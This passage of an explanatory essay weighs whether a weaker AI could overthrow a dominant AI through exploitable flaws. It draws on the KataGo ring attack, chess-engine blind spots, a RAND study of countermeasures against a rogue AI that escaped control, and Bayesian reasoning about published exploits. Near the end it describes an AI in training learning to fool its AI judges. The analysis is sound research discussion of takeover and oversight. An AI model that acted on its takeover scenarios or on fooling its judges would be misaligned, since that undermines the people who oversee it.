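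Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, won two games this way against the program Deep Fritz in a 2002 match that ended 4–4. Four years later a program beat him decisively in the last major match between a person and a chess computer. Such methods still worked occasionally, as in 2008, when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat the program Rybka in a very fast game that lasted 271 moves. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Rybka was badly short of time when it missed a fortress, a position in which the side with more pieces can't break through.

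Faster computers and better methods closed most of these gaps. According to ChessBase, programs now use tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with six pieces or fewer, so nobody can trick them there. In blocked positions, a program can play many very fast games against itself. If they all end in draws, it treats the position as a draw without working out why. Both repairs cover a whole class of positions at once, whereas KataGo's developers have had to train it on rings one kind at a time.

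Chess programs still have some blind spots. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* reports that even programs built on neural networks struggle with closed positions in which extra pieces are useless. In April 2025, Stockfish rated its position against a rival, Leela Chess Zero, as almost certainly winning. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress. The Spectator's *Man and machine* adds that Stockfish still won the match.

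A wrong judgement doesn't always lead to a bad move. In *CHESS#1244*, Datta describes a locked position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which one side has far more pieces but can't make progress. A program defending the smaller side evaluates the position as losing, yet finds every move it needs to draw.

An incumbent's flaws might be like those of modern chess programs, real but seldom decisive. A chess program that mistakes a draw for a win usually loses little, while KataGo's mistake about rings makes it lose the game. But the chess evidence is incomplete, because it comes mostly from people looking for flaws by hand, and people playing KataGo that way had not worked out the ring attack. In 2023 FAR AI suggested attacking Leela Chess Zero with a trained adversary. It expected chess programs to be harder to exploit than Go programs, because in chess even search with hand-written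 rules is enough for superhuman play.

### Would an AI that can reason have such flaws?

New attacks beat both the retrained versions of KataGo and a program built on a different type of network. These results count against the view, held by some readers, that the ring attack exploited a quirk of one type of network that new training would soon remove.

A better objection is that KataGo doesn't really understand Go, but relies on shortcuts where a human player would count liberties and apply a rule. An AI capable of seizing power would presumably understand the world much better than KataGo understands Go, so many of its flaws might disappear. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this plausible but highly uncertain.

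People are the best evidence that general intelligence is not enough to protect against manipulation. They evolved among others who tried to deceive them, and they are good at spotting manipulation. Yet some cult members, according to the essay, have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. The language model that lost coins to a much smaller model that lied to it could also reason, but it used its reasoning for arithmetic.

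Reasoning may help more with recovery than with prevention. People often leave cults and warn others, whereas KataGo would fall for the same trick a thousand times in a row. The FAR AI essay suggests that a system might not need to be flawless if it could detect an attack and learn to resist it during the attack. But the essay also warns that attackers can influence what such a system learns. A challenger could stage a harmless attack to make the system change itself in a harmful way.

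How much robustness an incumbent needs depends on which losses it can survive. The essay sets a deliberately low standard, counting the problem as solved even if attackers can permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. They may also divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the damage isn't permanent and they eventually run out of tricks. An incumbent that barely met this standard could suffer repeated embarrassing defeats and still hold power. The argument for hope therefore depends on the incumbent having a flaw whose effects last, which is a much stronger claim than that it has flaws.

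### Could a challenger get close enough?

One reader of the Go results argued that they help attackers mainly against AIs that don't change. When a company sells access to a well-behaved model, an attacker can practise on a fixed target, perhaps hiding the attempts among billions of ordinary queries. An AI that has escaped human control and keeps training new versions of itself offers no such target.

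In an early example of a target's owner limiting access, IBM would not show Garry Kasparov any of the games its chess computer Deep Blue had played, according to Prospect's *Escaping checkmate*. In their 1997 match Kasparov chose unusual openings, hoping that the machine would handle them badly without its prepared moves. The plan backfired, and he lost. In the second game, the computer's earlier play had impressed him so much that he didn't look for a fairly simple way to force a draw. A challenger might likewise overlook a real flaw because it assumed that a stronger opponent must have covered it.

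Only a few studies have examined how anyone could fight a powerful AI in practice. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, assesses three methods the United States might use alone and at short notice against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. It finds none of them reliable.

The most drastic method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them. Another method is to shut down the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. But stored copies of the records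 would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

The last method is closest to a challenger. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI to find and delete it. He thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. To compete, a hunter might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. A built-in kill switch would help people stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI could exploit it.

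In Vermeer's scenario, the hunter's main advantage is computing power. The rogue AI has to scavenge it from machines it has broken into, while people can give the hunter whole data centres. An entrenched incumbent would already own the data centres, so it would have this advantage instead of the challenger. The study's most promising option is therefore little evidence that a challenger short of resources could win without an exploit.

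### Does influence follow resources?

There is reason to expect a small challenger without exploits to stay small. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has examined what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and an equally good strategy. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so the AI would have 1% of the total.

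If an incumbent holds the 99%, the same reasoning applies to a challenger with the remaining 1%. The incumbent can match whatever the challenger does, so the challenger should expect to keep about 1%.

Christiano treats the strategy-stealing assumption as a starting point and lists many ways it could fail. For instance, an AI with 1% of all resources might invest everything it has in future influence while people invest only a tenth of what they have. The AI would then account for 1 unit of the 10.9 invested, or about 9%. A small group that doesn't mind destroying the world could also threaten to do so unless it gets half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy that threat.

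An exploit violates the assumption more clearly. If wins in Go were proportional to training compute, an adversary with 14% of KataGo's compute would win about 12% of their games (14 in every 114), but it won 97%. Copying the ring strategy would have helped KataGo only if its opponent shared the flaw and built rings too.

But the incumbent can also search for exploits, even if it can't copy the one the challenger found. A small challenger therefore needs an advantage that isn't reflected in its share of resources, such as having a private copy of the incumbent or the incumbent not knowing that the challenger exists.

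Time might be another advantage. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable. A digital system can store complex values exactly and correct any copying errors, so the values need not drift as they do between human generations. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt such an institution.

An exploit would be intelligent action, so their claim does not rule out a successful challenger. Exact copying also preserves any flaws, which would make a very stable incumbent more like a frozen Go program. Even a 0.1% chance of a successful challenge each year would leave an incumbent with only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. However, the incumbent could bring the yearly risk close to zero by preventing anyone from ever building another challenger.

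### If no AI can be made robust

FAR AI's 2023 essay gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the robustness problem before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These rough odds are personal judgements, but they imply an 80% chance that the first such systems will be open to catastrophic exploits, and a better than even chance that somebody will eventually fix the flaws in their successors. A challenger's best opportunity would then come early, before the incumbent had used its new abilities to repair itself.

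The history of codes and ciphers is the essay's example of defenders pulling ahead. For decades, code-breakers defeated nearly every cipher that anyone designed. A US standard from 1975 fell in 1999, but its replacement, adopted in 2001, was still standing when the essay appeared. (A cipher that has survived for decades can still fall to a new discovery.)

If no AI ever becomes robust, the essay suggests several outcomes. AIs might constantly exploit one another. They might hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do, or agree not to attack and perhaps rewrite themselves so that they couldn't. One AI might also gain a large enough lead to defend itself against all the others. Deterrence would be less stable than it is with nuclear weapons, because victims of a cyberattack often can't tell who launched it and many more parties have the means to launch one. An agreement would require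 each AI to check that the others had rewritten themselves.

Under mutual deterrence, a weak AI with a good exploit might gain concessions without displacing anyone. But it would have to convince the incumbent that the exploit worked. Demonstrating it would show the incumbent what to repair, and the incumbent might not believe a threat without a demonstration.

### Counting only what broke

Published exploits are a biased sample, because an attack that works makes a better paper than one that fails. FAR AI's essay divides defences against attacks on machine learning into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has seriously tried to break. This is a useful warning about untested defences, but it proves less as a general law, because one can always say that a surviving defence hasn't yet faced a serious attempt.

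The record also leaves out flaws that nobody found. The ring exploit was nearly one of them. Wang and colleagues considered stopping the adversary's training when it was making little progress, but they let it run, partly because they had idle processors. If they had stopped, the published record would have suggested that the patch against the passing exploit had made KataGo safe.

A worked example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence that decisive flaws are *general*, meaning that even an AI far stronger than its rivals normally has a flaw that a weaker rival could find and use. They then learn about the known exploits, and they judge this evidence to be four times as likely if such flaws are general as if they are not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor:

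new odds = old odds × 4 = (5 to 95) × 4 = 20 to 95

This gives a new credence of 20/115, or about 17%. With a factor of ten it would be about 34%.

Suppose the factor of four came from assuming that an attack on a strong system succeeds 80% of the time if flaws are general and 20% of the time if they are not. Suppose also that five teams each attacked a different system and only the successful ones published. The chance of at least one success is then almost 100% if flaws are general and 67% (1 − 0.8^5) if they are not. A report that at least one team broke a strong system is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if flaws are general, and reading it raises the credence from 5% to just 7%.

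Two features of the Go work justify a larger factor than that. The researchers chose Go in advance because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, so their success is stronger evidence than one picked out afterwards. New attacks also kept working after determined efforts to repair the programs.

The factor should also be smaller because KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by self-play with similar designs, so their shared flaw counts as little more than one case. Treating Go, poker and language models as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of four, would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 77%. That would be far too confident, because nearly all the beaten systems were fixed and their attackers could test them freely. An exploit that beat a system which hid its weights, watched for attacks and learned during the contest would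 justify a much larger factor than any case so far.

How much the Go result should change someone's view of an incumbent AI also depends on what they expected beforehand. When Gleave began the project, about half of the people who told him it was a waste of time thought he was very unlikely to find a flaw, and the other half thought such flaws obviously existed. Someone who already expected Go programs to have flaws, whatever might be true of future AIs, should hardly change their mind about an incumbent because one was found.

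A particular challenger's chance of winning is lower than the 17% credence that such flaws are general, because the challenger must also find the flaw in time and make its victory last. If it had a 20% chance of doing both when a flaw exists, its overall chance would be about 3.5%, up from 1% before the evidence.

### A well-meaning incumbent has the same problem

The argument for hope applies whichever side has good goals. If a weak AI could topple a strong one that was hostile to people, another weak AI could topple a strong one that was protecting them. In its essay, FAR AI points out that even an AI that sincerely wants what is best for humanity does harm if a hostile government or a rival AI can trick it into doing so.

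A well-meaning incumbent might be easier to attack than a hostile one. As Christiano points out, an AI that acts on people's wishes can be attacked by deceiving or threatening those people. It may also need to let people inspect and correct it, which gives attackers more opportunities. A hostile incumbent could keep its weights secret and ignore everyone.

Exploits could also help to create a hostile incumbent. Many plans for keeping a powerful AI safe use other AIs to judge its behaviour during training, and the AI in training may learn to fool its judges instead of behaving well. One reader told FAR AI that this would mostly waste effort, because people would notice each trick and correct the judge. Gleave largely agreed about the simplest kind of training, but he doubted that correcting the judge would work once the AI's actions were too complicated for people to assess, because they could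 no longer tell when the judge was wrong.
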